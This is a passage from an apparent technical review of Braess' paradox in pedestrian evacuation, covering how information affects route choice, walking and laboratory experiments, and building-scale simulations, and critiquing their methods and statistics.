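| Public passage to the lobby | 45 + 0.6x | visitors |
| Staff passage to the lobby | 0.3x | staff |
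| Public door from the lobby | 0.8x | visitors |
| Staff corridor from the lobby | 120 | staff |

At equilibrium, 250 visitors take the main exit and 75 go through the public passage and the public door. The 100 staff go through the staff passage and the staff corridor. All 425 people need 150 seconds.

Now a sign shows visitors the staff passage. They stop using the public passage, and 150 of them go through the staff passage to the public door. That slows the staff passage from 30 seconds to 45, so the staff switch to the main exit. The main exit now has 275 users instead of 250, and everybody needs 165 seconds. Visitors take 15 seconds longer than before, although they have learned of a faster way to the lobby and can still use all their old routes.

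If everyone knew every link, Braess' paradox could not occur in this building, because the network is series-parallel. Ruling out the informational version requires a stricter condition. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that it is impossible, whatever the link times and whatever each group knows, if and only if the network is a chain of one or more parts in which every route through a part has a link that no other route through that part uses. The building does not meet this condition. The main exit bypasses the lobby, so the network does not divide into a chain, and the visitors' new route has no link of its own, because it shares the staff passage with one route and the public door with another.

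The proof is easiest to follow when separate corridors lead from one hall to the outside. Suppose a group learned of a corridor and then took longer to get out.

1. Every corridor that this group used before must have become slower, or the group would simply go back to it. The same holds for any other group that became slower.
2. Groups that did not become slower are not in any of the slowed corridors now. If such a group were in one, the corridor would have been a faster choice for it before.
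3. The slowed corridors together therefore hold no more people than they did. At least one of them holds no more than before, so it cannot have become slower, which is a contradiction.

The last step of the argument fails for the building with the lobby. The visitors' new route is slow because people on other routes also use its links.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that few road networks meet their condition, and infer that the informational paradox is hard to rule out. Buildings are more likely to meet it, since parallel staircases from one hall do, as do two pairs of doors with a lobby between them. A later paper, *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019), adds that the paradox cannot occur in ring networks. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition is enough in a case that is common in buildings, where the staff already know every link and the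 visitors then learn of all the links they were missing. In that case, the new information cannot make the visitors' evacuation longer as long as the network is series-parallel.

Even where the stricter condition holds, it protects only the group that receives the new information. The earlier example with locked doors is a chain of two pairs of passages, so it meets this condition. Half the people had no key to the first short passage, the other half had no key to the second, and everyone needed 3.5 minutes to get out. If the first half get their missing key, their time falls to 3 minutes and the other half's rises to 4.5. If the other half then get theirs, both groups take 4 minutes. Each group gains half a minute from its own key but loses a minute to the other group's. The arithmetic is the same if the groups lack information instead of keys, so each group could truthfully tell a building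 manager that its new signs had helped, even though everyone now takes longer to get out.

### Choosing by the queues people can see

An evacuee who knows every corridor and its length may still know only where the current queues are. Choosing a route on that basis is close to the short-sighted behaviour that Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn expect in emergencies. It can work poorly when a building is just starting to empty, because the queue that will delay people may not have formed when they choose.

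The three-phase example can be rerun with people who choose a route at r based on the current waits and then keep to it. Three people a second arrive at r, 120 in all. Each narrow corridor passes one person a second. In an empty building, the shortcut takes 30 seconds and the old routes take 50.

Without the cross-link, people at r can see a queue form at r–a, but none has formed at the other narrow corridor, b–s, because it is a 40-second walk away and nobody has reached it yet. So each second, one person takes r–a, the most it can pass without a queue, and two take r–b. All 120 people have chosen a route by the time the first person reaches b. Eighty of them must pass through b–s one at a time, and the last gets out after 130 seconds.

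With the cross-link, the first 30 people take the shortcut, as they did with full foresight. After that, one person a second joins the queue at r–a and two take r–b, where everything still looks clear. Both streams head for b–s, so nobody uses a–s. The last of the 120 people gets out after 150 seconds.

| What people at r know | Clearance without the cross-link (s) | Clearance with it (s) | Mean journey without (s) | Mean journey with (s) |
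|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queues, including future ones | 110 | 120 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Present queues only | 130 | 150 | 63.3 | 70 |

When people cannot see far ahead, both buildings take longer to clear, and the delay caused by the cross-link doubles from 10 seconds to 20. A screen at r showing the current wait at every door would not help, because the last person chooses a route after 40 seconds and the queue at b–s forms only after 50. If people who reach a could see the queue at b–s and change their route, the last ten would take a–s and the building would clear slightly sooner, in 140 seconds.

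### The same choice in a continuous stream

Lassarre and colleagues studied a case where queues already exist. In their closed loop, travellers who reach the destination go straight back to the start, so the number in the network never changes. The layout is the one with the ten travellers, where the cross-link takes no time. Each narrow link releases one traveller every ω minutes, and each wide link takes T minutes however many are on it. With N travellers in the loop, the scaled density is

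α = N·ω / T.

The table gives the travel time at the user equilibrium in multiples of T.

| Scaled density | Without the cross-link | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The paradox occurs at densities between 1 and 4. It is worst at 2, where the old routes can only just carry the whole stream without queues and the cross-link doubles everyone's time. The delay equals the full time the cross-link saves in an empty network, as it did for a steady stream of people in the queueing model.

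When travellers go round a loop, with ω = 1 and T = 10, ten of them have a scaled density of 1, at which the cross-link makes no difference. The effect peaks at 20 travellers, when the cross-link raises the travel time from 10 minutes to 20.

These figures assume that travellers have settled into an equilibrium. Lassarre and colleagues then simulated the loop with random travel times, at densities from 0.1 to 4.4, and let each traveller choose a route at the start based on the current queues. This weakened the paradox at medium densities but worsened it at high densities. Some travellers still used the shortcut above a density of 4, although nobody would at equilibrium.

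Random variation in the queues probably explains this. The rule sends a traveller to the shortcut whenever the wait at each narrow link is less than T. Just above a density of 4, the average wait is slightly longer than T, but the queues fluctuate, and whenever both are short, a few more travellers take the route through both links. The simulations stop at a density of 4.4, so they do not show whether the harm persists in a much denser crowd.

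When travellers could choose again at A, the average time almost matched the equilibrium, although fewer of them used the shortcut. When they based their choice on their own last ten journeys on each route, the times were further from the equilibrium, especially at high densities, and varied widely from run to run. The results were similar when they remembered only two journeys.

The results for the loop and for the 120 people at r seem to conflict on whether looking at present queues makes the paradox milder or more severe. They differ because people choose at different times. In a loop that has been running for a long time, people can use the present queue to help predict the queue a few minutes later, but in the first minute of an evacuation they can learn almost nothing from it about corridors that nobody has reached. The loop is therefore a better guide to a stadium that takes half an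 hour to empty than to an office floor that takes two minutes.

### Memory and live information

Bittihn and Schadschneider tested whether better information would eliminate the paradox, using a more detailed model of road traffic. Each road is a row of cells, each cell holds at most one car, and a car moves forward only if the next cell is empty, so jams can spread back through a junction. In earlier work, they had set the route choices themselves. When cars turned at random with fixed probabilities, the paradox appeared with about 10 to 30 percent of the cells occupied. At higher densities, the jams fluctuated too much for travel times to be stable. When each car kept to one route, the paradox appeared at almost every density above 10 percent (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2018, *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies*).

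Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, compared two kinds of driver who choose their own routes. One kind remembers its own travel times over the last 30 rounds. The other gets a forecast like that of a navigation app, calculated from the number of cars now on each road. Both kinds choose a route at random one time in ten, and otherwise switch only if the expected times differ by enough to make it worthwhile.

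In a network where the new road should raise the travel time from about 764 steps to as much as 978, it slowed both drivers who relied on memory and drivers who used live forecasts. Traffic settled into a steady equilibrium when drivers relied on memory, but swung around an equilibrium when they used live forecasts, because they responded to the same forecast in the same way and so made it wrong. Forecasts for the route over the new road were at times off by more than 100 percent.

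Another of their networks is more worrying for anyone planning live signs. The new road there should have cut the time slightly, from about 691 steps to about 670, and it did for drivers who relied on memory. With live forecasts, all three routes took longer than the two old ones had taken without the new road, although the forecasts were never off by much more than 30 percent. The average split of drivers among the routes was close to the equilibrium, so the delay came only from the swings around that average.

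Real traffic includes both drivers who rely on memory and drivers who rely on live forecasts. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) tested five mixes of the two, from all memory to all forecasts, in the network where the new road does harm. The paradox appeared in all five. As more drivers used forecasts, more of them changed route from one round to the next. When all drivers used forecasts, about half changed route each round.

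Evacuees don't have 30 earlier rounds to remember, so they are closer to the drivers with live forecasts, except that each evacuee chooses only once or twice. Route use would then swing between successive groups of evacuees rather than with one person's habits. One wave of people would see an empty cross-link and fill it, the next would see the queue and avoid it, and the link would look empty again by the time the third arrived.

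## Experiments with people

Most of the evidence so far comes from formulas and simulated travellers, and few tests have involved people. In 2025 Wang and Lv wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had observed Braess' paradox among pedestrians. The virtual-reality studies they cite deal with route choice in general. Wang and Lv tried to produce the paradox with a real crowd.

### Twelve evacuations in Wuhan

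Wang and Lv recruited students aged 21 to 26 at Wuhan University of Technology and built the five-link network at walking scale. The narrow corridors were 9.6 metres long and 0.4 metres wide, the wide ones 17.2 by 2 metres, and the cross-link 5 by 2 metres. Opening the cross-link increased the number of routes from two to four. Groups of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 people, half of them women, went through each layout once, for a total of 12 trials. Everyone had walked the whole area beforehand. On a start signal, they had to reach the destination as quickly as possible. A camera on a neighbouring roof, about 25 metres up, filmed them at 25 frames a second, and Wang and Lv used tracking software to extract each person's path.

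Adding the cross-link, which created the four-route layout, shortened both the mean time and the completion time (from the first person entering to the last one leaving). Many of the differences in individual evacuation times were not statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

Those significance tests are hard to interpret in either direction. They compare the times of individual evacuees as if each person were a separate observation. But nobody can overtake in a corridor 40 centimetres wide, so one slow starter holds up everyone behind. Each layout therefore had effectively one observation at each group size.

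The bigger difficulty is that the layout made the paradox very unlikely to appear. The groups were far larger than the one to four people for whom the static formula predicts harm, and large groups gained a detour round both bottlenecks. Everyone also started on the same signal, and in the queueing model the shortcut does not delay a crowd that starts together. Wang and Lv write that, given the set-up and the demand, their negative result "was to be expected". Their trials are decent evidence for something few designers would have doubted, that a wide passage helps people stuck behind narrow ones.

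The order of the trials also complicates the results, because all the two-route trials came first. Wang and Lv think this made people more familiar with the old routes and influenced their choices after the cross-link opened. Such familiarity would hide some of the effect of a new corridor, good or bad. Practice may also have sped up the later trials, and tiredness may have slowed them. Wang and Lv ran each condition only once to limit fatigue, which they accept leaves the results more exposed to chance.

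### What the calibration measured

Wang and Lv fitted their two models to the mean times from the trials by trying every combination of values on a grid. The limited-knowledge model had an error of 0.79 seconds, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary user equilibrium. This difference is small given that the limited-knowledge model has an extra adjustable parameter, especially since Wang and Lv used the same trials to fit the models and to judge them.

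The travel times also cannot determine the gap between people and the width of a file separately, because the corridor formula uses only their product. A gap of 0.8 seconds with files 0.4 metres wide fits as well as 1.6 seconds with 0.2 metres. The walking speed of 4 metres per second was an assumption, and if the students ran more slowly, the fitted delay per person includes the resulting error.

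The errors give a rough idea of how small an effect such trials could detect. At ordinary walking speed, the static formula predicts that ten people in this layout would lose about a quarter of a second each. Wang and Lv had one run of each layout, but if mean times vary by 0.9 seconds between runs, an experimenter would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that delay at the usual 5 percent level.

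### Paid players on a screen

Economists have tested the same network for longer, with students who choose routes on a computer and earn more when their journeys cost less. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) found that players converged on the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the first of that study's two experiments, based on an earlier version of the paper.

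Six groups of 18 players travelled from O to D, playing 40 rounds on a network without a cross-link and 40 on the same network with one. Each user of a narrow link paid 10 points for every person using it, each user of a wide link paid 210 points however many used it, and the cross-link was free. At equilibrium, nine players take each route without the cross-link and everyone pays 300 points. With it, all 18 take the shortcut and pay 360. Players started each round with 420 points and kept what was left, so adding the cross-link cut the equilibrium payoff from 120 to 60. After each round they learned how many people had taken each route. Three groups began without the cross-link and three began with it, and the order made no difference. By round 40 with the cross-link, every player in all six groups was taking the shortcut.

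The group size of 18 was well chosen because, by the range formula for the five-link network, the shortcut does harm at these costs with between 14 and 42 players. With 18 players, a narrow link also never costs more than 180 points, which is less than 210, so the shortcut is always the lowest-cost route. A player who noticed this would not need to guess what the others would choose.

Aoki and colleagues repeated the game in Japan with 144 students in eight groups of 18, and added a third phase with the cross-link closed again. In the control condition, the mean payoff fell from 95.5 points without the cross-link to 46.5 with it, then rose to 96.3 when it closed. All 144 players earned more in the first phase than in the second. The third phase is the most useful part of the design for comparison with Wuhan, because a loss that disappears when the link closes cannot come from tiredness or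 boredom.

Most players did not foresee the loss. After 40 rounds without the cross-link, they saw the network with it and said which of the two they would rather play next. Across all conditions, 83 of the 144 preferred the network with the cross-link. After 40 rounds on that network, only 10 still preferred it, and six of those were in the condition where players had both voted for the link and offered money for it.

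Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, likewise found that players' adjustments to a new link reinforced the predicted fall in payoffs. Traffic came close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations. A simple model in which players repeat choices that have paid well could reproduce their main features.

The payoffs make the harm look larger than it is. In the 18-player game, journey costs rise by 20 percent but payoffs fall by half, because the experimenters subtract the cost from a fixed sum. Evacuees have no fixed sum, so the 20 percent rise in cost is the figure to compare with a rise in evacuation time.

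### More routes and less feedback

A network with two identical routes and one shortcut is so simple that players may find the equilibrium easily. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested a more complex network with 180 students in ten groups of 18. It has four routes in two pairs. Every route has one link with a fixed cost of 130 points and one congestible link, which costs 20 points per user in the first pair and 10 in the second. At equilibrium, 3 players take each route of the first pair and 6 take each route of the second, and each player's cost is 190. A free cross-link is then added to each pair, connecting its two congestible links. At the new equilibrium, 6 players take the shortcut in the first pair and 12 take the one in the second, and each player's cost rises to 240.

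All groups played 60 rounds with the cross-links and then 60 without them. The cross-links came first so that experience of the old routes could not discourage players from using the new ones. Half the groups saw everyone's routes and payoffs after each round. In the other half, each player saw only their own payoff and how many people had shared their route. The table converts the payoffs into mean journey costs.

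| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, no cross-links | 200.9 | 199.4 | 190 |
| Full feedback, with cross-links | 227.5 | 235.6 | 240 |
| Own route only, no cross-links | 199.1 | 194.8 | 190 |
| Own route only, with cross-links | 223.0 | 234.6 | 240 |

With full feedback, about 9 of the 18 players took a shortcut in the first round and about 16 did in the last. Players given less feedback moved to the shortcuts more slowly and earned 11 percent more over all 60 rounds. Better information did not protect the group, as was also the case with the live forecasts for drivers.

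Players differed greatly in how often they changed route. In a session that Gisches and Rapoport call typical, one player took the same shortcut in all 60 rounds, while four others changed route almost every round on both networks. Bittihn and Schadschneider report that in earlier laboratory games, players kept changing routes without the cross-link but settled on one when it was present. The two findings are compatible if the earlier games had a single best route, as the 18-player game does. With two shortcuts of different capacity, the better choice depends on what everyone else does, so a player can keep looking for it indefinitely.

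### What sixty rounds can say about one alarm

An evacuee gets one round. The nearest equivalent in the games is the first choice, when only about half the players took a shortcut, and half is not enough to do much damage. In the original 18-player game, if z people take the shortcut, half of them from each old route, the mean cost changes by

(5z² − 30z) / 18 points.

Up to six people can use the added route without raising the mean. Nine people raise it by 7.5 points, 16 by 44 and all 18 by 60. If a crowd in a single evacuation divided among the routes as the players did in their first round, its loss would be about an eighth of the loss predicted at equilibrium.

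In the first ten rounds on Gisches and Rapoport's network, journeys cost 12 or 13 percent more with the cross-links than without them, compared with 18 to 20 percent more in the last ten. Some of the early gap may come from the order of play, since the players had practiced for 60 rounds before they used the network without cross-links, although order made no difference in the game of Rapoport and colleagues. Even so, most of the harm appeared within a few rounds, long before the players' choices had settled.

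Evacuees' first route choices would probably also differ from the players'. The players read instructions that explained congestion and showed how to calculate the cost of a route, so they knew from the start that crowding raises a link's cost. Evacuees who judge only by the lengths on a floor plan would all take the shortcut immediately, without any learning.

Daily use of a building could have a similar effect. Staff who take a passage every morning, when it is nearly empty, learn that it is fast. When an alarm sounds, their habits are as settled as those of players in round 60, but they formed them in uncrowded conditions. The laboratory games don't test this, because the number of players stays the same from round to round.

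The games are more informative about drills. As players gained experience, they crowded onto the cross-links more and earned less, even though they knew the costs, saw the results and had a financial reason to avoid congestion. Repeated drills at full occupancy could therefore teach people to overuse a harmful passage, unless someone tells them which way to go.

Playing more rounds would not remove other differences between the games and a real evacuation. Players commit to a whole route before they learn what the others have done, whereas a walker at a junction can see the queue ahead and turn round. Players see congestion as a number on a screen, and no one physically blocks their way. The stakes are also low. Gisches and Rapoport's players earned $15.57 on average, plus $5 for turning up. The games show that people who want to minimise a cost will choose routes that produce the paradox,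 but only a walking test can show whether crowding in a corridor causes the delays that the paradox depends on.

### A walking test that could find the paradox

The Wuhan layout would need one large change, lengthening its wide corridors from 17.2 metres to 53. With everything else the same, the shortcut would then save 9.6 seconds in an empty layout. Using Wang and Lv's constants, it would increase the mean time for groups of 15 to 60 people. The worst case is a group of 20, whose mean time would rise from 20.5 seconds to 23.7. The longer corridors would also remove the other obstacle to a fair test, because the detour through both of them would take at least 28 seconds and nobody in a group of up to 60 would gain by using it.

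How people enter matters as much as how many there are. If the 20 people start together, the queueing model predicts no delay from the cross-link, because it does not count the same wait twice. If people entered in a stream, the queueing model would predict harm as well. With Wang and Lv's constants, each narrow corridor can pass 1.25 people a second. A stream of 2.5 people a second would just fit through the two old routes without queues, and opening the cross-link would add the full 9.6 seconds to each journey from about the 48th person onwards. Over a stream of 100 people, the mean loss would be about 5 seconds. A test with both kinds of start would show which model suits corridors better. A negative result from a simultaneous start alone would not rule out the paradox.

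It would help to measure the effect of crowding before letting people choose their routes. The organisers could first send half the group along each old route, then everyone along the shortcut, then everyone but one along the shortcut. These runs would directly measure the three times in Colombo and Holden's condition. If the group gets out no later when everyone takes the shortcut than when it divides equally between the old routes, crowding onto the shortcut does not produce the paradox at that group size, and there is little point in testing free choice. If the group gets out later, runs with free choice will show whether everyone ends up taking the shortcut.

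Half the groups should use the layout with the cross-link first and half should use it second, as in Rapoport and colleagues' laboratory experiment, or the cross-link should open and close again, as in Aoki and colleagues' laboratory game. The group should be the unit of analysis, as it is for most of Gisches and Rapoport's data. If mean times vary by about 0.9 seconds between runs, four runs of each layout would be enough to detect a three-second delay.

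Repeated runs with the same people would measure learning, and only the first run resembles an evacuation. Estimating first choices requires new groups that each see only one layout and have not walked the site in advance. Six groups of 20 for each of the two layouts would require 240 people.

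## Simulations of whole buildings

A walking test of one small layout would need 240 volunteers, so a test of a whole shopping centre is unlikely. A computer model can hold tens of thousands of people, and closing a staircase in it is easy. The usual way to look for Braess' paradox in an existing plan is to close links and check whether the building empties sooner without them.

### A mall with twelve staircases

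Wang and Lv applied their corridor formula to Wushang Dream Plaza, a mall in Wuhan with nine floors above ground and more than 200,000 visitors on peak days. The model covers only the first and second floors, and leaves out the basement, lifts and escalators. People from higher floors enter the model at nine points where their staircases reach the second floor. Wang and Lv simulated crowds of up to 50,000 people.

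The network has 51 nodes and 93 links. Two of the nodes and 25 of the links are imaginary, and connect all the starting points to a single origin and all the exits to a single destination. The other 68 links are corridors and staircases, which allow 8,407 routes.

The lengths and widths of these links show that each starting point has its own staircase, 40 metres long and 2 metres wide, leading to an exit. People can also walk out onto the second floor, take one of three central staircases of the same size, and cross part of the first floor to an exit. The corridors are 5 to 20 metres wide. Each central staircase leads to a separate part of the first floor, so each of the 8,407 routes uses exactly one of the twelve staircases.

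The paradox is therefore unlikely to appear in the mall. In the five-link network, the shortcut does harm by taking people through two narrow corridors in a row. In the mall, the worst bottlenecks are all side by side, and no route goes through two narrow staircases. The paradox is still possible, because people can walk some corridors in either direction and the plan therefore fails Milchtaich's test.

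The formula gives a time of 10 + 0.08x seconds for a staircase with x people on it. The shortest route by a central staircase takes 25 seconds in an empty building. At a user equilibrium, everyone therefore keeps to the nine outer staircases until each holds about 190 people, or roughly 1,700 in all. As expected, Wang and Lv found that small crowds used the outer staircases and larger ones spread to the central ones. The price of anarchy first rose with demand and then fell back towards 1. When people misjudged travel times, many crossed to the central staircases even in small crowds, and the price of anarchy was much higher.

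### Closing links in the mall

Wang and Lv removed each link in turn and recalculated total person-time. It never fell, whether people knew the travel times or misjudged them.

Removing one link at a time can miss a harmful pair. Suppose the ten travellers had two instant cross-links side by side. Closing just one would leave everyone with a 20-minute trip, and only closing both would bring back the 15-minute one. The mall has 2,278 pairs of links and far more combinations of three or more. Thunig and Nagel (2016), in *Braess's paradox in an agent-based transport model*, point out that deciding whether a network contains the paradox is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large network.

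Wang and Lv also tested some of these combinations by removing links at random, one after another, as a fire or an attack might, until no route was left. They did this 500 times for each of five crowd sizes, from 10,000 to 50,000 people. On average, total person-time rose exponentially as links disappeared. Removing a link sometimes reduced total person-time when people misjudged the travel times, but never when they knew them. Wang and Lv count these reductions as cases of Braess' paradox.

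Misjudgement probably explains these cases better than selfish choice does, since none occurred without it. It also caused most of the delay in the earlier example of ten people and a corridor they did not need.

The lack of cases among well-informed people is weaker evidence than 2,500 runs might suggest, because all the crowds were so large. If 10,000 people spread evenly over twelve staircases, each staircase takes about 77 seconds, of which 67 are waiting. When waiting makes up most of the time, selfish choices are close to optimal, so a closure can improve little. If the mall has a harmful range of crowd sizes, it is more likely to be around a few thousand people, when they are just beginning to use the central staircases. Realistic walking speeds might move that range higher, since everyone in the model runs downstairs at 4 metres per second.

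### Starting points that move, and forty routes at a time

The model fixes only the total number of people. The number at each starting point adjusts along with the routes, so if one staircase is crowded, some of its people start at another instead. In the real mall, getting from the first starting point to the second means covering about 140 metres of the second floor, which takes 35 seconds even at a run. In the model this move is instant, and people can't make the actual walk because no route may pass through another starting point.

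When a staircase is closed, the people who would have used it start at other staircases instead, with no added travel time. This breaks the condition that the same people start from the same places before and after a change, and it makes the closure look less harmful than it would be. The finding that no closure helped is therefore more convincing.

But letting people choose where they start can also hide the harm a connection does. In the earlier two-room example, opening a door between the rooms raised the total from 125 to 150 person-minutes because people from one room crowded into the other's exit. If people could choose their room, they would crowd into that exit from the start, and the total would be 150 with or without the door. If a mall's upper floors fill unevenly, its second-floor corridors could cause this kind of harm, and the model could not detect it.

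The other doubtful assumption affects only the runs in which people misjudge times. In theory, each of the 8,407 routes should then attract at least a small share of the crowd. To keep the calculation manageable, Wang and Lv updated only the 40 quickest routes at each step, and stopped after 5,000 steps or once the results changed by less than a thousandth of a second. The result approximates a stochastic user equilibrium, and the approximation may shift when a link closes, because a different set of 40 routes is then updated. Wang and Lv write that they ruled out numerical errors in the cases where removing a link helped, but their check could have missed this effect, since a change in the list of routes is not a numerical error in the usual sense.

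The list might explain why closures helped only in damaged networks. In the intact mall, when a closure removes some of the 40 routes on the list, others take their place. Once damage has left fewer than 40 routes, nothing replaces a closed one, so closing a slow route removes a bad option. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by repeating some of the runs with a longer list.

### A powerhouse in two versions

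Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno (2026), in *Braess's Paradox in Underground Powerhouse Evacuation*, report the paradox in a simulation that moves each person separately. They used Pathfinder, a commercial evacuation program, to model a power station's three-floor powerhouse from its construction drawings. They simulated 163 people, matching the average number present during the last two major overhauls.

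The simulations used two versions of the same building. In one, people walk down to an exit at the bottom. In the other, they climb to an exit at the top, as they would from an underground powerhouse. Everyone starts from the same position in both versions and walks at 1.19 metres per second on level floors, 0.70 down stairs and 0.40 up stairs.

| | Clearance time walking down (s) | Clearance time climbing (s) |
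|---|---|---|
| All stairs open | 279.3 | 448.8 |
| Main stair blocked | 313.8 | 428.6 |
| Central stair blocked | 279.3 | 448.8 |
| Rear stair blocked | 285.9 | 460.5 |
| All stairs open, people guided | 233.9 | 263.2 |

Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno call these figures required safe egress times, but the figures are clearance times because they include no time for detection, warning or getting ready.

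With all stairs open, 97 of the 163 people took the main stair. Blocking it lengthened the average walk by 40 percent in both versions, from about 148 metres to 208. People walking down took longer to clear the building, as one would expect, but people climbing cleared it 20 seconds sooner than with all stairs open.

There is some reason to call this Braess' paradox. The two versions differ only in stair speed, so the layout cannot explain why the same blockage helped one crowd and hurt the other. Blocking either of the other stairs never helped, which suggests that the benefit came from relieving the busiest stair. Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno attribute the benefit to the severe queue that forms when people climb slowly, and a rough calculation supports them. If only the 97 displaced people walked further, each walked about 100 metres more, which takes about 85 seconds on the level in both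 versions. But if the flow through a stair falls in proportion to walking speed, a 60-second wait on the way down becomes 105 seconds on the way up, so the detour is then quicker than the queue for people at the back.

Most people were worse off, however, when the main stair was blocked. In the climbing version, the median individual exit time rose from 171.2 to 215.1 seconds. The claim therefore rests on clearance time alone, which is the exit time of the last person in each run. If smoke made the building deadly after 440 seconds, the blocked version would be safer, since everyone would be out in time. If the building became deadly after 200 seconds, more than half the people would be out with the stair open and fewer than half with it blocked.

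The statistical test doesn't support the claim either. Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno used a rank test to compare the 163 individual times in the open building with the 163 in the blocked one, and they take the significant difference (p = 0.002) as confirmation of the paradox. But individual times typically rose when the stair was blocked, even though the clearance time, which the test doesn't cover, fell. The result is therefore evidence that blocking the stair delayed people. Also, as in the Wuhan trials, the times of people who queue behind one another are not independent observations.

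Each case ran only once, so a 4.5 percent improvement could depend on where a few people happened to stand. Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno defend the single run by arguing that random starting positions would mix the effect of position with the effect of the building. They could have avoided this by drawing a hundred sets of starting positions and running each set twice, once with the main stair open and once with it blocked. The spread of the results would show whether the 20-second difference could be due to chance.

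### A busy stair without an equilibrium

Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno describe the run with all stairs open as a user equilibrium, because everyone looks for the quickest way out. People do choose selfishly under Pathfinder's "locally quickest" rule, but they choose as they go, and the program does not calculate a split across routes in which nobody could get out faster by switching.

The guided run is good evidence that the crowd was far from such a split. Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno divided the people into nine groups by location and gave each group instructions, which reduced the number on the main stair from 97 to 36. Everyone got out within 263.2 seconds, compared with 448.8 seconds when the same people started from the same places without guidance. If the last person out in the unguided run was among the 61 whom the instructions moved to other stairs, he or she could probably have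 saved about three minutes by switching stairs, even if no one else had switched.

In *Modelling dynamic route choice of pedestrians*, Kemloh Wagoum, Seyfried and Holl (2011) describe a similar rule in another program, and it too can leave people in a slow queue. After ten seconds in a jam, a simulated pedestrian looks for other exits in view, watches someone in each queue for one to three seconds, and estimates the time from that person's speed. A pedestrian who knows the building switches only if the new exit would take less than about two thirds of the time expected at the current one. Someone facing 90 seconds in a queue would therefore ignore an exit that takes 65. In a test with 200 people, switching by this rule still shortened the evacuation compared with always taking the shortest path.

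The powerhouse resembles the room in which Cristiani and colleagues used an obstacle to send people to a neglected exit, a result that they too present as reproducing Braess' paradox. In both cases the blockage helps because people have overlooked a quicker way out. If the powerhouse crowd had reached an equilibrium, fewer people would have taken the main stair, and blocking it might not have helped. In the fastest evacuation in the powerhouse study, 36 people used the main stair. Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno did not test whether the stair is needed, which would require guiding people equally well with it blocked.

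The study does show that free choice worked badly in this model. Guidance that every simulated person obeyed cut the clearance time by 41 percent for the climbing crowd and 16 percent for the descending one. It also halved the spread of individual times among the climbers. Without guidance, the climbing crowd took at least 1.7 times as long as necessary, since even better instructions may exist. A gap of that size is consistent with Braess' paradox but does not prove it, because free choice can be inefficient even when no route has been added, as on Pigou's two roads.

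Taufiqqurrahman and Sudiarno go further and call the paradox "purely a unique characteristic" of underground buildings. Their own mechanism suggests otherwise, because a queue depends on the number of people as well as their speed. If stair flow is proportional to walking speed, about 285 people walking down would queue for as long as 163 climbing, and blocking the main stair might well help the larger group too.

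In support, they cite an "efficiency paradox" that Shanshan He and colleagues reported in 2025 for lifts in a deep subway station. A lift can be an added link, but one that runs beside a staircase from the same hall to the street is a parallel route, and an extra parallel route delays nobody at a user equilibrium. *Optimization of Evacuation Efficiency of Deeply Buried Subway Stations with Elevator Assistance* (2024) lists the percentage of passengers who choose the lift among the factors that affect evacuation time. If a modeller fixes that percentage in advance, a lift can delay people for reasons unrelated to Braess' paradox. Suppose a lift brings up 20 people every two minutes, and the stairs take six minutes. Sixty people can use the lift and still be out within six minutes. If the modeller assigns 200 people to it, the last person needs 20 minutes. The crowd isn't at an equilibrium,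 because that person could have climbed the stairs in six.

### Pedestrians who learn from repeated runs

A detailed simulation can reach an equilibrium by letting simulated people repeat the same trip and learn from it. Crociani and Lämmel (2016), in *Multidestination Pedestrian Flows in Equilibrium*, combined this learning with a model of people walking on a grid. They tested the combination on a set of transport paradoxes. The walking model generally agreed with a small laboratory experiment on speed and density.

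*Cellular Automaton Based Simulation of Large Pedestrian Facilities* (Crociani, Lämmel and colleagues, 2018) explains the method in a study of New York's Staten Island ferry terminals. The floor is divided into squares 40 centimetres wide, each with room for one person, so density cannot exceed 6.25 people per square metre. In the first run, everyone takes the shortest path. The program then records how long the trips took, lets some of the people choose new routes on that basis, and runs the simulation again. For the ferry terminals it did this a hundred times. The crowd moves towards a user equilibrium if people count only their own time, and towards the system optimum if they also count the delay they cause others.

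The program estimates that delay by measuring how long a link stays congested after a person leaves it. Suppose a door lets through one person a second, and 40 people are waiting behind someone who has just passed. Without that person, each would have got through a second earlier, saving 40 seconds in total. The queue also takes 40 seconds to clear if nobody else joins it.

According to Thunig and Nagel, Braess' paradox appeared among the simulated pedestrians because they queued before the fork, where they could not yet choose a route. When they reached it, the route over the cross-link was still the quickest, however long they had waited. Thunig and Nagel rebuilt the situation in a simpler queueing model designed for road traffic. One traveller sets out every second for an hour, 3,600 in all. The narrow links and the cross-link take one minute each, the wide links take ten, and each of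 the five can pass one traveller every two seconds. Together, the two old routes therefore have just enough capacity for everyone. The mean times below are calculated from Thunig and Nagel's totals.

| | Mean trip (minutes) | Travellers on the cross-link |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-link closed | 11.4 | none |
| Cross-link open, queues stay on their link | 17.6 | 816 |
| Cross-link open, queues spill back past the fork | 33.0 | 3,600 |

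The case without spillback is a good check on the queueing model's delay formula. In an empty network, the shortcut takes 3 minutes and an old route takes 11, a saving of 8. At this arrival rate, the formula predicts a lasting delay equal to that saving, so trips should settle at 19 minutes. In the simulation, they settled at about 20.

In the case with spillback, the first narrow link is too short to hold a long queue. A traveller at the fork would take an old route only if the wait ahead exceeded eight minutes, but the link fills long before the wait reaches that length, and the rest of the queue backs up onto the road that everyone uses. All 3,600 travellers therefore take the shortcut. They pass at half the rate they arrive, so the delay grows as long as people keep coming.

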